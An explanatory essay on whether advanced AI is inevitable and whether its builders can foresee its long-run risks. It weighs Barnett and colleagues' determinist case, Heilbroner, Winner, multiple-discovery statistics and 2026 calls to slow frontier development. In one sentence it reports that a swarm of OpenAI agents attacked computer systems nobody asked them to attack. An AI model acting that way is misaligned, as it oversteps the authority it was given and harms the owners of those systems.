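# Is the course of AI development inevitable, and can the people building it foresee its long-run risks?

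## The two claims and the arguments behind them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that takes intelligence in people, such as writing, programming, recognising what is in a picture and planning. People who argue about its future often make two claims together. The first is that advanced AI will come whatever anyone chooses to do. The second is that the researchers who build it are badly placed to see where it leads because they are absorbed in immediate problems. These claims are separate, and evidence for one often does not support the other.

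The inevitability claim, that people will develop advanced AI whatever choices anyone now makes, belongs to an older family of ideas. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it. Scholars of technology mostly prefer the opposite view, that societies shape their machines. Yet nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, computer scientists included, describes it as at bottom out of control, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?*

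Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace the modern claim of inevitability to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist. In 1983 Vinge published the first statement that a technological "singularity", a point beyond which human affairs could not go on as before, was certain to come. Ten years later he gave three reasons: technical progress keeps accelerating, machine intelligence will at some point grow explosively, and people will do whatever it takes to get there before their rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later claimed only that the outcome was likely, but Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, returned to the stronger claim in a 2023 book. Fisher and Severini conclude that such predictions rest mostly on beliefs about how history unfolds, which technical skill does not settle.

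The question has become practical for frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace that month. In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. If the course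 of AI development is inevitable, such steps delay it and perhaps change little else, but if it is not, the people taking them are making a very large decision, and it matters how well they can foresee the long-run risks.

### The argument for inevitability

The fullest recent case for the claim is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). All three worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, before moving to a start-up called Mechanize. The move angered some people who had relied on Epoch as a watchdog, and Fortune quotes one campaigner who called Besiroglu a traitor. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI systems, and the essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. The company's declared aim is "the full automation of all work", according to a post quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for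 ‘Automation of All Work’*.

The paper compares history to a stream running down into a valley. It argues that people can at most put barriers in the stream's way, and that the water reaches the valley floor regardless, though people like to imagine humanity as a ship's captain who picks the destination. The paper reasons that each invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on learning to grind lenses, and that people discover this tree of dependencies rather than design it. As evidence it cites multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same finding or invention, and the convergence of societies that had no contact with each other. For example, when Hernán Cortés reached the Aztec empire in 1519, he found irrigated fields, street grids and a standing army.

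One objection to the claim that AI development is inevitable is that technological restraint has stopped human cloning and nearly ended nuclear power in the United States. Technological restraint is a decision to delay, limit or forgo a technology that people could build. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power had substitutes in coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. They think nuclear weapons are the fairer test because nothing else does what those weapons do. Many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread.

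AI, on their account, resembles the weapons. A machine can in principle do any task, so a country that declines to use AI will fall far behind the rest. Machines that replace workers will also beat machines that help them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could turn out a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. The argument then runs as follows:

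1. Once the prerequisites of an invention exist, someone soon makes it.
2. Attempts to forgo a technology fail when it gives quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages to those who adopt it.
3. Advanced AI gives such advantages, and AI that replaces workers gives more of them than AI that assists workers.
4. So people will automate virtually all human work, whatever anyone now chooses.

The argument depends mostly on its premise about restraint. Companies are already putting great effort into advanced AI, so whether inventions in general arrive on time matters less than whether anyone could stop this one. On that point the essay concedes more than its title suggests. It accepts that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology, and denies only that they can forgo it altogether. The argument therefore predicts that full automation will come eventually, and a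 delay of several decades would not refute it.

The words "quick, overwhelming" raise a separate problem. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, Drago, the co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, objects that they make the position unfalsifiable. Whenever people hold a technology back, a defender can say that its advantages cannot have been decisive. The objection is fair because the essay, as written, offers no way to measure an advantage before the outcome is known. A defender could repair the premise by choosing a measure in advance, such as the gain in output or military strength within ten years of adoption, and checking past cases against it.

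The premise about AI's advantages links enormous gains from AI to full automation, but AI might bring those gains while people stay in the work. Drago expects a large market for tools that let them, because people who fear for their jobs will pay to remain useful. He admits that someone must build those tools early, while ordinary people still have the income to buy them. If he is right, advanced AI could be inevitable without full automation being inevitable. The premise also depends on machines being able to do every job. Fisher and Severini count the possibility of non-biological intelligence among the questions in this debate that nobody can settle by scientific proof.

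Drago's argument about the job advertisement is less convincing. He argues that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it. But Barnett and his co-authors think the outcome is good and that people can hasten it, so they have good reason to hire. The advertisement does show that they gain from being believed, which justifies checking their examples carefully but not rejecting their premises. They offer much less support for the claim that full automation is desirable than for the claim that it is coming. Keller, who calls himself a technodeterminist compared with most people, says in *Water Above the Ocean* that their case for its desirability is a paragraph and a half of possibilities with no argument.

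Amodei took a similar view in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, untenable, and described its creation as "probably inevitable" from the moment the transistor was invented. His reason was replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same work if one person or firm stopped. If one company held back, he expected others to build the technology nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, he expected authoritarian states to carry on. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still thought a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he had come to think slowing down necessary. He sees no real choice about whether AI comes but a great deal of choice about how and how fast, and he wrote that the risks depend heavily on choices by the people who build AI and the societies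 that govern it.

### The argument about foresight

The claim about researchers has no comparable manifesto. Its starting point is a remark of the kind that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped bring about the AI boom of the 2010s, made to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, when he described researchers as pursuing "little goals". Laid out step by step, the argument is this:

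1. AI researchers attend chiefly to the technical problem or result immediately ahead, at the expense of later effects. This is near-term focus.
2. Near-term focus weakens their view of systemic consequences.
3. So their judgement alone is a poor guide to the long-run risks of AI.
4. Institutions might make up for the weakness.

Systemic consequences are effects that arise from wide use and from interaction with institutions, and that nobody would find by examining a single system. For example, a program that drafts job applications may serve each user well, but if every applicant uses it, employers lose a way to tell candidates apart. No test of the program would have shown this. Foresight means forming justified expectations about later developments and effects early enough to act on them. This excludes lucky guesses and correct diagnoses made after the damage is done.

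Studies of AI researchers could in principle confirm or refute the claim that they focus on the near term. It is harder to establish that this focus gives them poor foresight. A person can work on a narrow problem all day and still think well about its consequences, and close work might even help. Amodei comes close to arguing this when he writes that people who do not build AI systems every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how easily a clean-sounding story turns out wrong. (Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen.) But he is writing about the behaviour of AI models, and in the same essay he says that some risks from the indirect effects of rapid progress, such as changes in how people live or find purpose, are hard to anticipate. Builders may well understand AI systems better than anyone else without understanding society any better than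 other people do.

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about AI's long-run effects depend on metaphors, rules of thumb and assumptions about history, and they want a wider range of people to count as experts. On their account, researchers could give the long run their full attention and still be poor guides to it, because much of the subject lies outside their training. A company can help distracted researchers by giving them time and a reason to think about the long run, but if they lack the relevant knowledge, it has to bring in other people.

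The behaviour of researchers in 2026 fits the argument only in part, since some are looking ahead but find it difficult. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. People with no interest in the long run would not sign such a statement, although those who signed may be the ones who already worried most. Stephanie Chan of Google, a supporter quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, said that the speed of progress still surprises her after a decade in the field.

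Even if the builders are poor guides to AI's long-run risks, they may still be the best available. The premises also do not show that decision-makers should look elsewhere, which would require evidence that some forecasters, scholars or institutions do better than the builders, or improve the builders' judgement when they work together.

### Four combinations

Whether people can prevent something is a separate question from whether they can foresee it. Astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but can't prevent it. People who build a town on a flood plain could have built elsewhere, but a flood may still surprise them. Similarly, the course of AI development could be inevitable or not, whether or not the people building it can foresee its long-run risks, which gives four cases. Both claims are matters of degree, so real positions fall somewhere between these cases.

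If the course of AI development is inevitable and its builders cannot foresee its long-run risks, campaigns to stop AI are wasted effort, and a government that relies on the companies' account of what is coming will prepare for the wrong things. The government would do more good by spending money on preparation, such as help for people who lose their jobs and stronger defences against cyberattack. It would also do well to pay economists, historians and independent evaluators to look for effects the builders miss.

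If AI is coming regardless but its builders can foresee its risks well in advance, preparation is still the right policy, and it is easier because the knowledge already exists inside the companies. The law should then get that knowledge out through disclosure rules and protection for employees who speak up. Amodei held a similar position in January 2026. He thought the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable, and his first request was that the people closest to the technology tell the truth about it.

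The case for outside control is strongest if people can still restrain AI development but its builders foresee the long-run risks poorly. Restraint could then work, but the builders, who are best placed to exercise it, would not know when to do so. A government in that situation would want people outside the companies to share in the decision to slow or stop, and it would favour reversible measures, since it too might restrain the wrong thing.

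Both claims may also be false. *Pacing the Frontier* proceeds as if they are, describing a danger some way ahead that people could act on. It says that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. If both claims are false, policy has to give rivals a way to slow down together and to check that the others have done so. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, argues that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. If those incentives defeat every attempt at agreement, advanced AI will arrive as the inevitability claim predicts, even though different choices could have prevented it.

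## What "inevitable" can mean

People who call advanced AI inevitable may be making any of at least six claims, some much stronger than others, and different evidence would count against each. One person may mean that nothing in physics forbids machines as capable as people, while another may mean that such machines will take most office jobs by 2035.

| Claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
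| The technology is possible | A machine could do any job that a person can do | A physical limit that rules out such a machine |
| It will arrive eventually | Someone will build the machine one day | Research that goes on indefinitely without anyone building it |
| It will arrive by a given date | Someone will build it by 2035 | The end of 2035 without it |
| Technologies come in a fixed order | Nobody could build it before fast computer chips | A society that reached a later stage by its own efforts without the earlier one |
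| It will take a particular form | It will work alone and not as an assistant | Societies that have the same knowledge but settle on different forms |
| It will have particular social effects | It will cause mass unemployment | Wide use of the technology without those effects |

Saying that a machine will arrive by 2035 claims more than saying that it is possible, because a possible machine might arrive later or never. A claim about the order in which technologies arrive is different from both. For example, electricity may have to come before nuclear power even if a society with electricity never builds a reactor.

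### Possible, eventual and soon

Repeated failure to build something does not show that it is impossible. Philosophers such as John Searle and Colin McGinn, whom Fisher and Severini count among the strongest sceptics, doubt that anything but biology can produce real intelligence. It is easier to settle whether a machine can do a particular job. If a machine keeps accurate accounts, then machines can do that job, whether or not they understand the accounts.

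*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful version of the claim that technologies eventually arrive, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. Bostrom argues that neglected goals become easier to reach over time. Better instruments and wider understanding may make developing a technology take very little effort, or people may reach the same capability by another route. On this view, research funding affects when a capability arrives but not whether it does.

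The condition about development concerns science and technology as a whole. If governments banned AI research but other sciences carried on, the condition would still hold, and the conjecture would imply that somebody eventually builds advanced AI. If humanity died out or gave up research, the conjecture would imply nothing about AI. Bostrom also accepts that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology they could have developed. A ban on AI that lasted as long as science did would therefore refute the conjecture. But because the conjecture has no deadline, a ban that had lasted a century would not refute it while science continued, which makes it a poor guide to what will happen in this century.

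An event can be certain to happen eventually and still be unlikely to happen soon. If there is a 2% chance each year that someone builds a certain machine, the chance that it exists after *n* years is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 98% after 200 years but only 18% after ten. If the yearly chance were 10%, the machine would be no more certain to come eventually, but the chance of having it within ten years would be 65%. Evidence that the machine will come some day fits both rates equally well. It rules out "never", so anyone who took that possibility seriously should now think every date somewhat more likely, but it gives no reason to favour near dates over distant ones.

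People who name a date usually get it by extending a trend. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal mining, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but he argues that a steeper curve always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Theodore Modis, who studies growth in large systems, thinks progress as a whole is also an S-curve and that Kurzweil is looking at its middle.

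Early data cannot show whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve. An S-curve with ceiling *L*, growth rate *k* and midpoint *m* has the formula *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))). Long before the midpoint, this is almost equal to *L*e^(*k*(*t* − *m*)), which is exponential growth, so the early part of the curve gives very little information about where the ceiling lies. Modis ran into this problem when he fitted an S-curve to internet use in the early 2000s. He expected it to level off at about 72% of people, but Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92%. Even if he is right about progress as a whole, the curve might level off well above the point at which machines match people.

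### A fixed order of inventions

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Heilbroner made the classic case that technologies come in a fixed order. Karl Marx had written that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists. Heilbroner argued that the steam-mill came after the hand-mill because technology can advance along only one main path. As evidence, he cited cases of different people making the same discovery independently. He also pointed out that sudden leaps are rare, and that nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500, for example. He thought that many scientists could say in general terms what would be possible in 25 or even 50 years.

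He thinks two constraints explain the order. People cannot apply knowledge they don't have, and cannot build what their industries can't make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, had a design for a steam engine but struggled to make a piston that fitted its cylinder. Other industries also have to change to suit a new machine, and the capital for this builds up slowly.

Heilbroner called his case plausible but unproven, and said it could not supply a timetable. He also limited it to societies that want to develop such technology. Hero of Alexandria made a steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. The political theorist Winner (1977) notes in *Autonomous Technology* that the Greeks and Romans used another of Hero's devices, a cart on wooden rails, only to wheel gods onto the stage. A fixed order of development can therefore explain why AI had to wait for fast chips, but it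 does not show that a society with fast chips must go on to build advanced AI.

### How much the form is open

A fixed order also leaves the form of a technology open, as one of Heilbroner's footnotes suggests. To show that inventions come in clusters, he quotes S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying and four ways to make uranium explosive. Even if growing knowledge made flight certain, it did not determine which kind of aircraft people would use.

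In the 1980s the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker proposed that social groups settle such questions, an approach known as the social construction of technology. Their best-known example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled bicycle because it was daring, while other people thought it was dangerous. Makers tried many designs before these groups came to accept the low-wheeled "safety" bicycle. Pinch and Bijker concluded that historians should not explain a design's success by saying it was the best all along, because people first had to agree on what a bicycle was for.

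MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) gives the refrigerator as another example. Household refrigerators could have burned gas, and the column says they use electric motors because the electricity industry influenced consumers' choices. It does not compare the cost or reliability of the two kinds, so electric refrigerators might have won without that influence. Heilbroner's example of interchangeable parts is better evidence that a technology's adoption depends on social conditions. France tried the system first and England came to it independently, but it failed in both countries for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions.

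Winner later complained, in an essay that Technology and Society quotes, that ideas of this kind help historians reconstruct old choices but are "distinctly impotent" for the choices people face now. The historian Thomas Hughes's idea of technological momentum offers some help. Society can shape a technological system fairly easily while it is young. As the system grows, factories, trained staff, investors and regulations come to depend on it, and it begins to shape society more than society shapes it. A town putting up its first power lines can choose any voltage, but a country with millions of appliances can change its voltage only at enormous cost. If Hughes is right, a form of technology that was not inevitable at the start can become nearly so, and people who want a different one have to act early.

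### From machines to social effects

Winner used the phrase "autonomous technology" for any view that technology is out of human control and follows its own course. He wrote that the strongest form of technological determinism rests on two hypotheses. The first is that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition affecting every part of its life. The second is that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. Critics reply that nobody can separate the effects of technology from those of climate, religion, markets and other causes well enough to prove either hypothesis.

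Comparisons between countries can at least refute particular claims. Some engineers said the typewriter had brought women into office work, but Gilfillan pointed out that Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar industrial technology and very different political systems. Heilbroner therefore settled for a "soft determinism". Machines require certain skills and a certain kind of supervision, so he was confident that the computer would bring technicians and bureaucrats, but he would not say whether they would work under capitalism or communism.

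Winner's best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s the herders replaced their skis and dog sleds with snowmobiles, which let them do the annual roundup in a single operation. They no longer needed to stay close to the animals in winter, and the reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because the mechanised roundups strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, so they sold their animals and gave up herding, and a very equal society soon became clearly unequal.

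The herders' separate decisions to use snowmobiles added up to an inequality that no one intended. Winner suggests calling this technological drift instead of determinism. Drift can look inevitable to the people living through it. But if the families had foreseen the inequality, they might have shared the machines or kept up some of the winter herding, so poor foresight may explain part of what people regard as inevitable.

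Competition, on which Barnett and his co-authors rely, is another reason people may feel they have no choice. A historian studying one town over a few years will find people arguing and choosing, while over centuries and across many states, competition may have removed most of those who chose differently. Both descriptions can be true. However, competition removes only the choices that put people at a serious disadvantage. It might force every army to adopt guns but still let each choose the colour of its uniforms. To refute a claim that competition compels societies to adopt a technology, someone would have to find societies that went without that technology for a long time and stayed rich and secure.

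### Two readings of AI's course

Fisher and Severini divide writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect it to match human intelligence and transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt this. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil think the change is certain, and weak ones such as Bostrom think it likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis are willing to forecast technology over the long run but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics don't trust such forecasts, and the economist Daron Acemoglu would not estimate AI's effects more than ten years ahead.

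Fisher and Severini think transformationalists must show that intelligence need not be biological, that history follows stable patterns over long periods, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Someone who claims only that machines will one day match people does not need to prove all of this. Steady progress would be enough, and even slowing progress might be if the remaining gap is small. Exponential growth matters more for predictions that machines will match people soon or that progress will explode afterwards.

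In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of AI methods from their diffusion, the spread of useful products through the economy. A laboratory can improve its methods in months, but a hospital may need years to change how it works, so they expect AI to transform the economy over decades. Someone can therefore believe that very capable AI is coming soon and still expect its effects to come slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity a normal technology, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. It would be strong evidence against their view if hospitals, banks and courts handed their most important decisions to AI within a year or two of its becoming able to make them.

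Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He criticises predictions that people will gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government to AI. He argues that those predictions include the processes that make the loss worse but leave out the opposition it would provoke. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control smoothly, but it does not show that the opposition would win. Competition may also push people to adopt inventions they would rather not use.

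### Agents that replace workers and tools that assist them

Bookkeeping shows how these claims differ in practice. An AI tool might suggest entries for a bookkeeper to approve, while an agent would keep the books alone. If people can build a reliable agent of this kind, it could replace the bookkeeper. Bostrom's conjecture implies that someone will eventually build one as long as research continues, but he adds that people who obtain a capability need not use it in any particular way, or at all. There may also be a natural order in which tools come first, because a bookkeeper can catch their mistakes, though firms might still stop at tools.

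Barnett and his co-authors expect competition to push firms to adopt agents. Their argument is strongest where customers care only about price and accuracy, which may be true of bookkeeping. It is weaker where customers want to deal with a person or where the law requires someone to answer for mistakes. Wages matter too. Heilbroner observed that labour-saving machines are slow to catch on where labour is cheap and plentiful. If agents put many people out of work, wages would fall, and some firms would find it cheaper to hire people again. But lower wages would not protect workers once an agent cost less to run than a person needs to live on.

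Even if agents do replace workers, the effects on society depend partly on the law. Senator Bernie Sanders fears that AI could destroy about 100 million jobs within ten years, but he doesn't regard the harm as inevitable. Technology and Society reports that he wants health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. The same agents might cause high unemployment in one country and shorter working hours in another. One could test whether replacement itself is inevitable by comparing countries that have similar wages and the same AI. If one country kept people in work that agents could do, and was still as rich and secure as the others after several decades, replacement would not have been inevitable.

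## Do inventions arrive once they become possible?

Barnett and colleagues support their first premise, that someone soon makes an invention once its prerequisites exist, mainly with cases of multiple discovery. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing an electric current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day, 14 February 1876.

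If inventions depended on rare individuals, coincidences like these would be surprising. But a few famous examples cannot show how often such coincidences happen, or how many inventions were possible but never made.

### How common multiple discovery is

For at least a century, scholars have collected cases in which several people made the same invention or discovery. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 and concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place, whoever makes them. The blog Isegoria repeats some of their cases, including four people who formulated the conservation of energy in 1847 and nine who claimed to have invented the telescope. Some of those nine may have copied the others. The length of such a list also depends on how broadly its compilers define an invention. "The steamboat", for example, covers several quite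 different boats.

The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961 and argued that multiple discoveries are the normal pattern and single ones need special explanation. One of his reasons, as Brooke recounts, was that scientists worry a lot about being first. They hurry because they expect someone else to make the same discovery, so a discovery credited to one person may be one that others would have made if that person hadn't finished first. This is plausible, but scientists' fear of being beaten doesn't show that their rivals would have succeeded.

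In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy points out that lists of discoveries made by more than one person cannot supply a rate, because their compilers did not count the discoveries that only one person made. Clancy looked for actual rates instead. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database, found independent teams behind 2.9% of structures. The figure was far lower for American patents. The patent office decided 1,329 disputes between rival inventors from 1998 to 2014, equal to about 0.02% of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications over a similar period.

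For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter looked for independent work on about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. He found it for 105 of them, though for some this was only a workable description or a failed attempt. In 72 cases, or 38%, two or more people succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries, for example, independently discovered stainless steel. Potter tried to exclude copying, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock began after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Potter's count is high, but well short of Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant technologies at nearly the same time.

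The most likely reason for the gap between 38% and 0.02% is that important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy therefore thinks the most important parts of human knowledge would have developed much the same way without any particular discoverer, but many minor discoveries would be missing.

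Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. The premise that Barnett and colleagues use mentions only the knowledge and tools. They expect economic incentives to draw enough investigators to the problem. This extra assumption is often reasonable, but a change in law or funding could make it false.

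### What chance alone would produce

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that chance could account for multiple discoveries, in which several people independently find the same idea. Suppose there are 1,000 ideas to find and researchers make 1,000 finds, each equally likely to be any of the ideas. Some ideas will be found several times and others never. If each idea is found λ times on average, the probability that exactly *k* people find a particular idea is e^(−λ)λ^*k* / *k*!, according to the Poisson distribution.

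| Average finds per idea (λ) | Never found | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples among discoveries made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

If ideas are found once each on average, 42% of the discoveries people make are multiples, meaning that two or more people made them independently. A historian in that world would see many multiples and might well conclude that discovery was inevitable, even though researchers would have missed more than a third of the ideas within their reach.

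Nobody can count missed ideas directly, but the model can be used to estimate them. The number of ideas with three discoverers, divided by the number with two, should equal λ/3. A list with three doubles for every triple therefore implies that λ is 1. In 1978 the psychologist Dean Simonton compared the model with Merton's list and with Ogburn and Thomas's. He reports in *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, that the model predicted almost all the variation in how many discoverers each multiple had. He concluded that a large proportion of possible discoveries fail altogether and that scientific progress is largely indeterminate. In 1979 he examined 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, and found that chance explained the results best, followed by the theory that the spirit of the age produces discoveries and then the theory that they depend on genius.

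Potter's counts allow rough estimates. If 38% of discoveries are multiples, then in the model λ is about 0.9 and 41% of ideas are missed. Counting all 105 of his cases raises λ to about 1.4 and lowers the missed share to 24%.

These estimates are much less certain than the model's fit to the lists. The model assumes that every idea is equally easy to find, but some ideas attract many people and others attract none. Another thousand ideas that no one would ever think of would add a thousand to the number missed without changing the record of doubles and triples. Several models can therefore fit the record equally well but give different estimates of how many ideas people missed. The lists are also incomplete. Simonton suspects that they leave out many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If they leave out more doubles than triples, λ is lower than estimated and people have missed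 even more ideas.

Another difficulty is that people stop looking when they hear that someone has succeeded. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) accounts for this with a version of the model that counts a second proof of a theorem as independent only if it comes before news of the first has spread. Suppose other mathematicians would find a proof once every ten years on average, and news takes a year to spread. The chance of an independent second proof is then 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 10%. But if the first mathematician had given up, the chance that someone else would find the proof within ten years would be 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. So multiples can be fairly rare even when someone else would have made most of the discoveries within ten years.

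Clancy makes a similar calculation for research in general. If a project takes a year and the risk that someone else will publish first is 2–3%, then an idea that its discoverer drops has a 54–67% chance of going unpublished for the next 20 years. For an important idea, with a yearly risk of 10%, that chance falls to 12%. Clancy assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If neglected goals become easier with time, as Bostrom argues, a long delay is less likely.

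Wars help test these calculations because they separate researchers who would otherwise read each other's work. After the First World War broke out, scientists' citations of papers from the enemy side fell by 85% relative to the pre-war share, and the titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subjects that Americans had hardly studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. But American mathematicians' total output and the citations to it changed little once Soviet work became available, which may mean that the two sides had already found, or shared, the most important results.

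### The Aztecs, the wheel and lost technologies

The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for far longer, more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues note that, besides having similar farming, cities and armies, both peoples used the number zero, wove and dyed cotton, had currencies and built great stone monuments. They compare this with the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but both work like a camera. They conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

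Two societies are a small sample, and similarities chosen after the fact prove little when someone could list just as many differences. The Spanish, for example, had iron tools and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. Spain also did not invent zero, which reached Europe from India through the Arab world. European and Asian societies borrowed from one another for thousands of years, so they do not each provide independent evidence that history follows one path.

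Drago offers the wheel as a counterexample. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but not on vehicles, even though the Maya built roads, one over sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no animals fit to pull a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas loaded their llamas with goods but never harnessed them to anything.

The wheel shows that a society can have an idea, and much of what it needs to use it, and still leave it unused for centuries. But people in Mesoamerica may not have passed up anything useful, since a porter may do better than a barrow on a steep path. Crawford (2022) proposes that an invention must be technically possible and must also have a market. The Mesoamerican cart may have been possible but lacked a market. Defenders of the premise can accept this, but then they must claim that inventions arrive when they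 are possible and enough people want them. What people want depends partly on prices, laws and customs, which differ between societies and which people can change.

Lost technologies are harder to reconcile with the premise that inventions arrive soon after they become possible. According to Drago, people lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. The Greeks built a geared machine for astronomical calculation in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. People had already proved that both technologies were possible, so these gaps count heavily against the premise, though they are compatible with the weaker claim that technologies come eventually.

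Another objection is that the course of history can hardly be fixed in advance if it can depend on one person's judgement. In September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had passed the report on as a real attack, a nuclear war might have followed, and technology would have developed very differently afterwards.

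This is a good objection to the claim that advanced AI is certain. It is a weaker objection to the premise, which is about what happens while research continues. Political history can depend on individuals even if technology does not. A few commanders' decisions may have determined who won the Second World War, but both sides had working jet engines before it ended.

### Whether a delay can count as evidence

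Determinists can answer most of these cases by saying that people delayed a technology but did not prevent it. Builders did eventually get good concrete, for example. This defends the claim that technologies come eventually, which, like Bostrom's conjecture, sets no deadline, so no delay can disprove it. A researcher can test the claim that they come soon by working out when an invention's last prerequisite became available and counting the years until someone made the invention.

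Potter has since tried this across a wide range of inventions, using Anthropic's AI model Claude. He found that most could not have come much earlier than they did, according to *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Powered flight needed an engine that was light for its power. Such engines existed from about 1880, so the earliest feasible date for flight was the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew about fifteen years later, in 1903.

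This is probably the best evidence for the premise, better than a list of coincidences because it measures the delay itself. But such a study includes only inventions that somebody eventually made. It omits anything that has been possible since 1900 but that nobody has built yet, and including those cases would lengthen the average delay. Hindsight can also make delays look shorter than they were. Someone who knows that an aeroplane flew in 1903 will look for prerequisites that appeared shortly before, and may overlook a cruder design that would have worked earlier.

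A fairer test would have engineers list inventions that are feasible today but that nobody has made, and have determinists predict what share of them people will build within 20 years. If most were still missing by then, the premise would be doubtful. The list would have to exclude technologies that governments have banned, since those test the separate claim that restraint fails.

Even a good result would leave open what counts as a short delay between an invention becoming possible and arriving. Fifteen years hardly matters to a historian of flight, but it could determine whether a government has any time to write and test new laws on AI.

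### Chance in the history of deep learning

Barnett and colleagues apply their premise to AI with a single example. From the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, they infer that the computing power needed to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, after a short delay of about two years. But the example measures the delay only from the last prerequisite and takes the earlier ones for granted, including the chips themselves, the design of the model and a company willing to pay for the training.

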